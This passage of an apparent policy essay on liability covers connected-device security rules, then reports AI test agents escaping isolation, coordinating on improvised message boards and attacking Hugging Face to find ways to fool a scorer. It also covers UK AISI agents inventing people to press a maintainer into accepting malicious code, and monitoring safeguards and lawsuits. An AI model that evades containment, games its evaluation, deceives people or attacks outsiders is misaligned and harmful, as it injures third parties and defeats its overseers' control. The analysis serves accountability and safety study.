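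Enforcement has been mild. In 2025–26, OPSS assessed more than 100 products and checked over 200 makers' policies for handling reports of flaws, work it described as "building evidence for future enforcement". Its published enforcement actions for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 include orders about plywood, glass and toys but none under the connected-device rules. OPSS also helped companies correct problems informally, but its record that year gave makers little reason to expect a £10 million fine.

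### Old devices, imports and small makers

None of these laws does much about insecure devices that people already own. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that most of the Cyber Resilience Act will not apply to products put on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty applies to these older products too, even after the maker has stopped supporting them. A maker could therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are hijacking its old cameras, even if it does not have to repair them.

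People will eventually replace their old devices, but slowly, and until then someone else has to deal with infections, as the provider that quarantined its customers did. The UK tried to speed this up by applying its rules to unsold stock as well as new products. Makers complained to DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap goods already in warehouses.

Imports are harder to control. DSIT's researchers found that companies in China made a quarter of the products they mapped, and that 88% of brands sold through online marketplaces. Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker with no brand name on Walmart's website. If nobody can identify the maker, regulators can't fine it and security researchers can't report flaws to it.

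Governments can still put pressure on intermediaries such as online marketplaces. In November 2025, for example, the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards ordered a Chinese seller to withdraw a toy that was a choking hazard, and AliExpress removed the listing. This could work for cameras too, but regulators would first have to find the unsafe ones, which is harder because a weak password is less obvious than a loose part on a toy.

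Small makers object that compliance costs them more per device. If legal advice and testing cost £20,000, that adds 2p to each of a million cameras but £20 to each of a thousand. The makers DSIT's researchers consulted generally found the security requirements easy to meet, apart from stating an update period. They had more trouble working out which products the law covered and what paperwork it required. Clearer guidance would reduce those costs without weakening security, and the UK already lets makers declare their own compliance. Exempting small makers altogether would be harder to justify, because an attacker can use their cameras just as easily as anyone else's.

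Minimum requirements can also discourage makers from doing more. The UK made three of 13 guidelines mandatory, and a maker that meets those three has little legal reason to adopt the other ten. Panesar and colleagues warn that some makers treat their policies on reporting flaws as a formality. Defenders of the UK's approach can reply that most makers weren't doing even these three things, and companies told DSIT that they liked having the requirements phased in.

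The Cyber Resilience Act may raise the minimum standard in practice, because a maker that sells in both markets may find it cheaper to build one camera to the stricter standard. UK officials were still reviewing their law in August 2026. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), an invitation to a meeting with them, lists the response to the EU's Act as a topic for discussion.

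## AI agents under test that attacked outside organisations

Governments wrote the rules on connected devices to stop criminals from hijacking other people's cameras and routers. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of the AI agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal was directing the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of the agents, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

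### Warnings and decisions

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs before release. The company intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

Staff had several warnings that this isolation was failing. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training had started leaving notes for one another by mid-May. Later that month an internal team noticed an agent leaving such notes, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

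A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. Investigators found that agents had taken control of the service, so OpenAI rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response still didn't know how significant the message board was, though other staff had come across it twice.

Agents built a new message board the next day. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, from early on 11 July until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes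 the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and some records of search queries.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Its alarms had missed the attack on Hugging Face the week before. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement the next day.

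### What the agents wanted

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. These agents had found a way to produce the expected answer anyway, but they expected the scorer to also check how they got it, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

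Hugging Face had concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions. METR's account of their goal is probably more reliable, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the goal from the agents' actions. But OpenAI chose the period that METR examined and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that the report notes every important removal. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about wording, but it stands by its conclusions.

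The motive affects how much prevention would cost. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble almost for free, but a test made up only of tasks that earlier models have solved can't show what a new model has learned to do. OpenAI would have had to separate the impossible tasks from the merely difficult ones, which takes expert time.

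Some agents recognised that they were attacking an outsider without permission. A few refused to take part, but most of those already active on the message board joined in.

### Who paid

Hugging Face paid for the immediate response. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, while its own staff worked around the clock. It has not published the cost.

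Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Filters meant to protect third parties had raised costs for a third party that had just been attacked. A smaller victim might not have had the equipment to run its own model.

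Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. That may take each user only a few minutes, but nobody has published an estimate of the total time. To stage the attack, the agents had also used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and an account at a service that OpenAI does not name. Nobody has published a figure for the losses of these two outsiders either.

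Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and for the agents' transcripts. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that the computing power would support cyber defence across Hugging Face's community, so Delangue was not asking for compensation for the company's losses. OpenAI was helping with the investigation but had not publicly agreed to either demand. In an interview on 31 July, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading AI company in court.

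No compensation payment has been made public. In early September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face (Nusca, 2026, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*). Nvidia could easily afford a lawsuit, but OpenAI reportedly runs mostly on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would be suing an important customer.

More is known about OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI told a security conference in early August that its investigation had used 3 million hours of time on GPUs (the chips that run AI models). Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this at $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the chips from other research rather than spending extra money.

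The delays probably cost more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company mentions "great cost" but gives no sum. It also slowed down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Even with the delay, OpenAI had launched Astra by 4 September, about six weeks after admitting its part in the attack.

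### Safeguards before and after

OpenAI already had several of the safeguards that could have helped, but it had not applied them all to these tests.

| Safeguard | During the July tests | Announced afterwards | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers between agents and the internet | In place, but agents got past them | Two independent layers for risky work | Outsiders |
| Barriers between agents and OpenAI's systems | In place, but agents got past them | Stronger isolation and fewer shared services | OpenAI |
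| Alarms on the research network | In place | Wider coverage | OpenAI |
| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning | Used on other work, but not on these tests | Required for training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved | OpenAI and outsiders |
| Filters, instructions and action reviews from OpenAI's products | Absent | Limits on prompts and extra review before the models involved can run again | Outsiders |
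| Rule for stopping a test | On-call staff used their judgement | For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | OpenAI and outsiders |
| Training agents when to stop | Did not prevent the attack | More training to stop at impossible tasks and distrust other agents' instructions | OpenAI and outsiders |

Monitoring the agents' reasoning may be the most important addition. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this attack. No outsider has publicly confirmed the claim, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the safeguards work.

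OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. The 3 million GPU hours OpenAI spent on the investigation could therefore have covered monitoring for 15 million GPU hours of tests and training. OpenAI hasn't published how many hours it runs, so this doesn't prove that monitoring would have saved more than it cost. It does show that monitoring was affordable compared with the cost of a single serious failure, even without counting Hugging Face's losses.

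### The UK government's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests new models, had a similar incident later the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models to compare two simulated computer networks that agents had to break into. In 10 of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

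AISI had deliberately given these agents the internet access a human attacker would have, so they did not have to escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The agent also sent harmful files to real people.

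Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The comparison is less informative than it looks, because most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

AISI also cautions that some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could not succeed without going beyond the task, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. It adds that nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, and it is unsure when they understood that their targets were real.

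AISI found no resulting harm, largely because outsiders were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Its security team stepped in on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a general alarm detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

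The costs of this incident are not public either. The maintainer spent time reviewing a fake contribution, GitHub helped clean up, and taxpayers funded the investigation. AISI now plans to require a reason for any internet access, watch tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended method. It has also said it intends to have METR review the case.

### A culprit that could pay

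These cases should be much easier to deal with than a botnet attack, where the devices belong to thousands of unwitting owners. One company controlled all the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It could switch them off, had the money to pay for the damage, and admitted what had happened.

But victims can't count on identifying the culprit. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model was behind it. Its records included the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have worked out the answer alone, but OpenAI made the connection first, while investigating an attack on itself. Forlini reports that Anthropic found three similar cases only when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. If Anthropic had not looked, some of the people affected might never have learned who was responsible.

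In the earlier sum, *p* (the chance of having to pay for outsiders' losses) may be fairly high after a big attack on a technically skilled company. It will be lower when an agent interferes with a small website for an afternoon and the developer never checks. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some of these involved agents faking results or disobeying users, which need not harm outsiders.

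OpenAI had the most to gain from the tests. It learned what its models could do and could use the results to prepare them for sale, while Hugging Face bore a risk it didn't know about. The public also benefits if testing leads to better safeguards, so abandoning these tests would be a poor way to protect outsiders. Making the tester responsible for the damage would let it keep running tests but give it a reason to contain them.

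OpenAI and AISI both seem to have underestimated what their agents would do. OpenAI's mistake in June does not look like a simple case of saving money at a stranger's expense. OpenAI would have lost some time by stopping the test, but failing to stop it contributed to a two-week pause in training, an expensive investigation and bad publicity while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its own losses, *a* in the sum, were large enough that a company thinking only of itself would have stopped the test if it had foreseen them. AISI has no product to sell and exists to protect the public, yet it also failed to watch its agents closely enough.

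The threat of liability has little effect on a danger that nobody expects, but it can give companies a reason to look for dangers. It should work better now that developers and testers can no longer say they had no warning. AISI's agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI publicly described its own incident, so AISI had already been warned. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was an acceptable risk.

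All of this happened in tests of hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym tests. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. We therefore can't infer from the July cases how often agents in ordinary use will attack strangers. Most users never ask an agent to hack anything, which should reduce the rate further, but they run far more agents than any laboratory does in a test.

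## Lawsuits and liability rules for harm done by agents

Hugging Face has not publicly sued OpenAI over the July attack, but a nonprofit did in September 2026 and the state of California did in November. Neither suit is likely to compensate Hugging Face, because the nonprofit isn't asking for damages and any penalties California wins would go to public funds. News coverage up to late November mentions no ruling in either case, so the claims against OpenAI remain allegations except where the company has confirmed the facts.

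### A hacking claim from a group nobody hacked

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI and its parent foundation on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm its systems caused on their own.

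LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing someone else to, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant", the law's term for code such as viruses.

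"Knowingly" may be the hardest part to prove. OpenAI says its staff did not know about the attack while it was happening. LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth about something one already suspects. LASST can point out that OpenAI ran the tests without its usual filters and resumed them after agents had taken over an internal service. But staff who looked into an alarm and wrongly decided it was minor sound careless rather than deliberately blind, and carelessness is not enough under this law.

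LASST could also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which shows that some of them recognised they were attacking an outsider without permission. Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but whether they will do the same with a program's written reasoning is an open question.

The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the computers or data sue, and the damages can include the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. Hugging Face could therefore claim part of its clean-up costs without facing the economic loss rule, which would probably defeat a claim by a website that had only lost sales. LASST owned none of the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break another law.

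A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's complaint counts as such a loss the dozens of hours its employees spent giving briefings on the attack instead of doing other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), allowing a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. But that association had evidence of more than 200 hours, and the court did not count work done for the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can argue that LASST spent less time and that briefing people about AI risks is its normal work.

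LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Courts can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order, so this one could give OpenAI a reason to contain its agents even if the next victim never sues. The word "knowingly" is again a weakness, because OpenAI could say it had not broken the order if it failed to notice another attack. An order to monitor every test would be easier to enforce, but a judge may be reluctant to choose a company's technical safeguards.

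LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. OpenAI called the attack serious but said the suit was "completely without merit".

Whitmer is also a lawyer in a broader case brought by four other nonprofits in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and argues that none of them can reliably control their systems. Because the plaintiffs are challenging frontier AI development in general, they will have to persuade a court of much more than LASST will.

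### California's public nuisance claim

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs of escape, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also makes the externality argument that governments, businesses and other internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

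The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law too, but it doesn't have to show that it lost anything. The law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive practices, so the state can challenge both the tests and what OpenAI said about them.

Its other claim is public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is roughly something that harms health, or interferes with people's use of property or enjoyment of life, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. A polluted river is a typical example. The usual remedy is abatement, in which the court orders the defendant to remove the danger.

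Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts held former makers of lead paint responsible for a hazard in older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. OpenAI would have more trouble with that defence because it was running the agents itself.

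OpenAI has a better argument about the number of people affected, because the known victims of the July attack were Hugging Face, some of its users and a few other companies. California replies that almost any service connected to the internet could be attacked next, and says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state has not shown that all of these incidents affected outsiders. An agent that got into the wrong part of OpenAI's own network could count as a loss of control without affecting anyone else's computer.

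California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response to CNBC, in which the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also complained that the suit seems to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

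Other companies' failures are a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's newsletter, which accused the company of having "put growth and speed ahead of safety". OpenAI's decisions in June may support that, but stopping the tests would also have been in the company's own interest, as the previous section explained. California may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misjudged the danger than that it knowingly traded other people's safety for speed.

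### What counts as one violation

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total penalty depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation.

| One violation for each… | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $5,000 |
| Admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
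| Customer misled about safety (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

These totals assume that both defendants are liable for every violation and that the judge imposes the full $2,500. Even $3.5 million is only about half the likely value of the computing time OpenAI spent investigating the attack. If courts counted by incident or by agent, the penalties would add little to the costs the company already had.

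Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger penalty. In an earlier California case about pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted more than 270,000 violations, based largely on Johnson & Johnson's marketing materials and sales contacts, and set a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million in total. An appeals court cut that to $302 million. A judge in the OpenAI case would have to consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendants could afford, so the $5 billion in the table isn't a forecast. But OpenAI's statements to its customers may expose it to more liability than the harm its agents did to a stranger, much as D-Link's statements did when the US Federal Trade Commission sued it.

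California also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. Under the Unfair Competition Law, this generally covers only money that the defendant obtained from them. A ChatGPT subscriber who could show that they paid because of a false safety claim might qualify. Hugging Face probably couldn't recover what it paid its forensic specialists, because OpenAI didn't receive that money.

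### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has prevented defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have harmed someone from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. For example, if an agent breaks into a pharmacy's server while looking for a medicine its user wants, the company that deployed it cannot avoid liability just by saying that nobody told the agent to break in.

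The section does not make the defendant automatically liable. To win a negligence case, the pharmacy would still have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company didn't take reasonable care, that this caused the break-in, and that the law compensates the kind of loss it suffered. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that someone else was at fault. These arguments may be hard to separate from the forbidden one, since a lawyer who can't argue that the agent decided to do it may argue instead that no reasonable company would have expected that decision.

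The section also does not satisfy the computer crime law's knowledge requirement. LASST faces a further difficulty because the section applies to AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST, which chose to spend its own time on briefings.

The rule may still change what deployers do. In the first section's example, the deployer's chance of paying was 12.5%, below the 16% needed to make the safeguard worth buying. If section 1714.46 raised victims' chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the deployer's chance of paying would rise to almost 19%, and the deployer would buy the safeguard. The rule does not help victims who cannot find out whose agent harmed them.

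### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence law, the first victims of a new kind of accident are in the worst position, because the defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The law professor Ryan Calo raised this problem in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), noting that a robot can behave in useful ways its makers did not plan, and that courts may then struggle to find a person who should have foreseen the harm. That defense has weakened since July, because a company that runs hacking tests today can hardly claim that it never imagined its agents attacking an outsider.

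Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Anat Lior defends a version of it in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), based on the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the employer pays even if it hired and trained the driver properly. Lior would treat the AI system as the agent and the people or company behind it as the principal.

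An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the employee was acting outside the job, and OpenAI might argue this about agents that attacked a company unconnected with the test. But American courts have sometimes taken a broad view of what falls within a job. In a 1968 case, a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves on a dry dock and flooded it. The court made the US government pay because it was foreseeable that sailors going to and from a docked ship might cause damage. The agents' attack was more closely connected to their work than the sailor's act was to his, since they were trying to do well on the task OpenAI had given them.

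If courts treat agents like employees, they would still have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by an agent, because an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong. Breaking into a server is an easy case, because it would be wrong for a person too. It is harder to say how many requests an agent may reasonably send to a small website.

Noam Kolt is cautious about relying on the employment model. In *Governing AI Agents*, he argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. He wants liability alongside measures that make agents more visible to others, which would also make defendants easier to identify.

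The case for a negligence rule is that it rewards a company for taking precautions and lets it run useful agents without paying for every accident. But courts have to decide which precautions are reasonable, which is difficult while the technology is changing quickly. For example, an expert would have to explain why using 20% more computing power for monitoring was reasonable last year but may be inadequate now.

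There is a good case for applying different liability rules to different activities. A hacking test with the safeguards turned off is uncommon and remains dangerous even when the tester is careful, so it resembles blasting or storing explosives, to which courts already apply strict liability. The tester also gets most of the direct benefit. But courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, so applying it to hacking tests would probably take new legislation. Negligence fits better when a shop uses an agent to order stock.

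Neither rule works fully if the harm is greater than the company can pay for. According to the nonprofits' November complaint, Anthropic warned investors in an amended stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits want a court to restrain Anthropic, so they have reason to stress the most alarming passage, and companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Even so, a company that might cause more harm than it can pay for has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as Shavell's electricity company with its nuclear plant.

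In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after a smaller accident if it showed that the company had risked a disaster too large to compensate. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had money. The amount would depend on a jury's estimate of a disaster that didn't happen, which experts could dispute almost endlessly.

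### Splitting the bill

Most agents in ordinary use involve several companies. Suppose a travel company offers its customers an agent built on another company's model and running on a cloud provider's machines. A customer asks for the cheapest room in Lisbon, and the agent breaks into a hotel's reservation system to find unadvertised prices. The hotel spends $100,000 cleaning up after the break-in.

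The customer probably did nothing wrong, although that would change if they had told the agent to use any means necessary. The travel company decided which websites the agent could reach and whether it needed approval for unusual actions. The developer trained the model and may have seen it behave this way in tests. The cloud provider, or host, had the least influence over the agent's behaviour, but it could stop the agent and has records of what it did. Requiring the host to keep those records and respond to warnings would be more useful than making it pay for every break-in.

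If a court awards the hotel $100,000 and puts 60% of the blame on the travel company and 40% on the developer, the rule for dividing damages matters when one of them is bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the hotel gets $40,000 if the travel company has no money. Under joint and several liability, the hotel can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which then has to try to recover $60,000 from the travel company.

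California uses joint and several liability for economic losses, which helps outsiders because most harm by agents is likely to be economic. It may also lead developers to refuse customers who can't pay for the damage they might do, though a cautious developer could turn away careful start-ups along with reckless ones. If a travel company's agent harms a hotel, the developer can use its contract to make the travel company reimburse it, but the hotel can still sue either one.

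Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this harder. Their developer can't monitor every copy, switch one off or force users to install a fix, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. If the travel company had removed the safeguards, it would be reasonable to put most of the blame on it. Section 1714.46 covers companies that modify AI systems, so the travel company couldn't use the model's autonomy as a defense either.

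In *Open Robotics* (2011), Calo proposed limited immunity for makers of robots that anyone can adapt, because they might otherwise sell only closed machines with fixed uses. His argument partly applies to AI models. A developer can't foresee everything people will do with an open model, but it knows it can't recall the model, so it's reasonable to expect it to test more before release.

Making open-weight developers pay for all harm done with their models would also hurt some third parties, who use those models to respond to attacks. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with an open-weight model after its requests to commercial models were refused. Many open-weight models also come from China, and a victim in the United States may have no better chance of collecting from their developers than from a foreign camera maker. A strict rule could therefore discourage domestic developers from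 releasing models while foreign models stayed available.

### Europe's rules don't cover companies

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if they took reasonable care. Both buyers and bystanders can claim compensation.

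A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier than the old rules did. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could help people who have no access to an agent's records.

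However, only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face cannot. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss.

If an agent deletes a photographer's family pictures, the photographer can claim the cost of recovering them, but not if it deletes their wedding clients' pictures. If the agent only makes their booking page unavailable for a week, they can't claim for the lost bookings, because purely financial losses are also excluded. Financial losses that follow from covered damage do count, such as wages lost after an injury.

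The directive also drops the old rule that excluded the first €500 of property damage. This should help with small claims, though only if they are worth a victim's time.

The directive would not cover the July attack even if it happened in Europe next year, because the victim was a company and the agents took data rather than destroying it. OpenAI also never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service. The directive was written largely for people harmed by products that companies sell, and most testing happens before a product is sold.

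Free, open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplied it outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the resulting defects, so victims may still have someone to sue.

Hacked companies must rely on national law, which varies. French law can compensate purely financial loss under its general rule on fault. German negligence law mostly does not, unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim. The European Commission proposed another directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

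### Would developers stop looking for dangers?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has raised the objection that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. If a company looks for a danger and finds one, a victim can use that finding as evidence in court.

Suppose a model has a flaw that will cost outsiders $10 million and that the developer could fix for $2 million. If the developer never looks for flaws, victims have a 5% chance of proving negligence, so its expected liability is $500,000. If it finds the flaw and leaves it alone, internal emails raise that chance to 50% and its expected liability to $5 million, so it would rather pay for the fix. A developer that anticipates this saves $1.5 million on average by not looking, and outsiders lose $10 million.

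Both lawsuits give developers that haven't yet searched their records some reason to think that searching them is a bad idea. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's independent investigation, which OpenAI had invited. California is using OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents.

One reply is that ignorance isn't a safe defence under negligence law, because a court can find that a reasonable developer would have tested. Courts are more likely to do so now that other companies have discovered similar incidents. In the example, if victims had a 30% chance of winning because the developer failed to test, the developer's expected liability would be $3 million, which is more than the cost of testing.

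Another option is strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it knew about the flaw. Knowing about the flaw then does the developer no legal harm and helps it avoid accidents. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer. Sometimes the developer holds the only evidence, as when Anthropic found three incidents by going through its own tests. A developer in that position can save money by not looking, even under strict liability. Requiring developers to keep records and report incidents would address this more directly, especially if hiding an incident cost more than reporting it.

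Lawmakers could also limit how some evidence is used against developers. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. A similar rule could cover voluntary safety investigations. But victims may need those investigations to find out what happened, so keeping the facts secret would make attribution even harder. A better rule would let victims have the facts while limiting how much a developer's decision to investigate could count against it.

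A more generous approach gives companies immunity if they adopt agreed safeguards. Ohio took a similar approach to data breaches in 2018, giving businesses a defence to certain lawsuits if they reasonably followed a recognised security standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

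This could benefit outsiders if the safeguards prevented most of the harm and few victims would have won in court anyway. It would hurt them if certification became a formality, since victims would lose their claim against the developer and might be left with only a customer who had no money to sue. The developer would also have less reason to add safeguards that the standard didn't require. In the Lisbon example, a certified developer might owe the hotel nothing, and the hotel would have to recover all $100,000 from the travel company or bear the loss itself. A law could avoid this by protecting certified developers only from punitive damages, so they would still have to pay for the clean-up.

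## Small harms from ordinary users' agents, and tracing them

The hotel in the Lisbon example lost $100,000, enough to justify hiring someone to find out whose agent broke in. In April 2026 an agent in Melbourne caused a stranger to lose their place on the waiting list for a Pilates class. Few people would sue over that, and the stranger may never have learned what happened.

### The gym waiting list

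Andrew Bird, head of AI at the software company Affinda, used OpenClaw to help him book popular classes at his gym. OpenClaw is free software that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and messaging apps, and Bird ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that it could book classes well beyond the gym's time limit.

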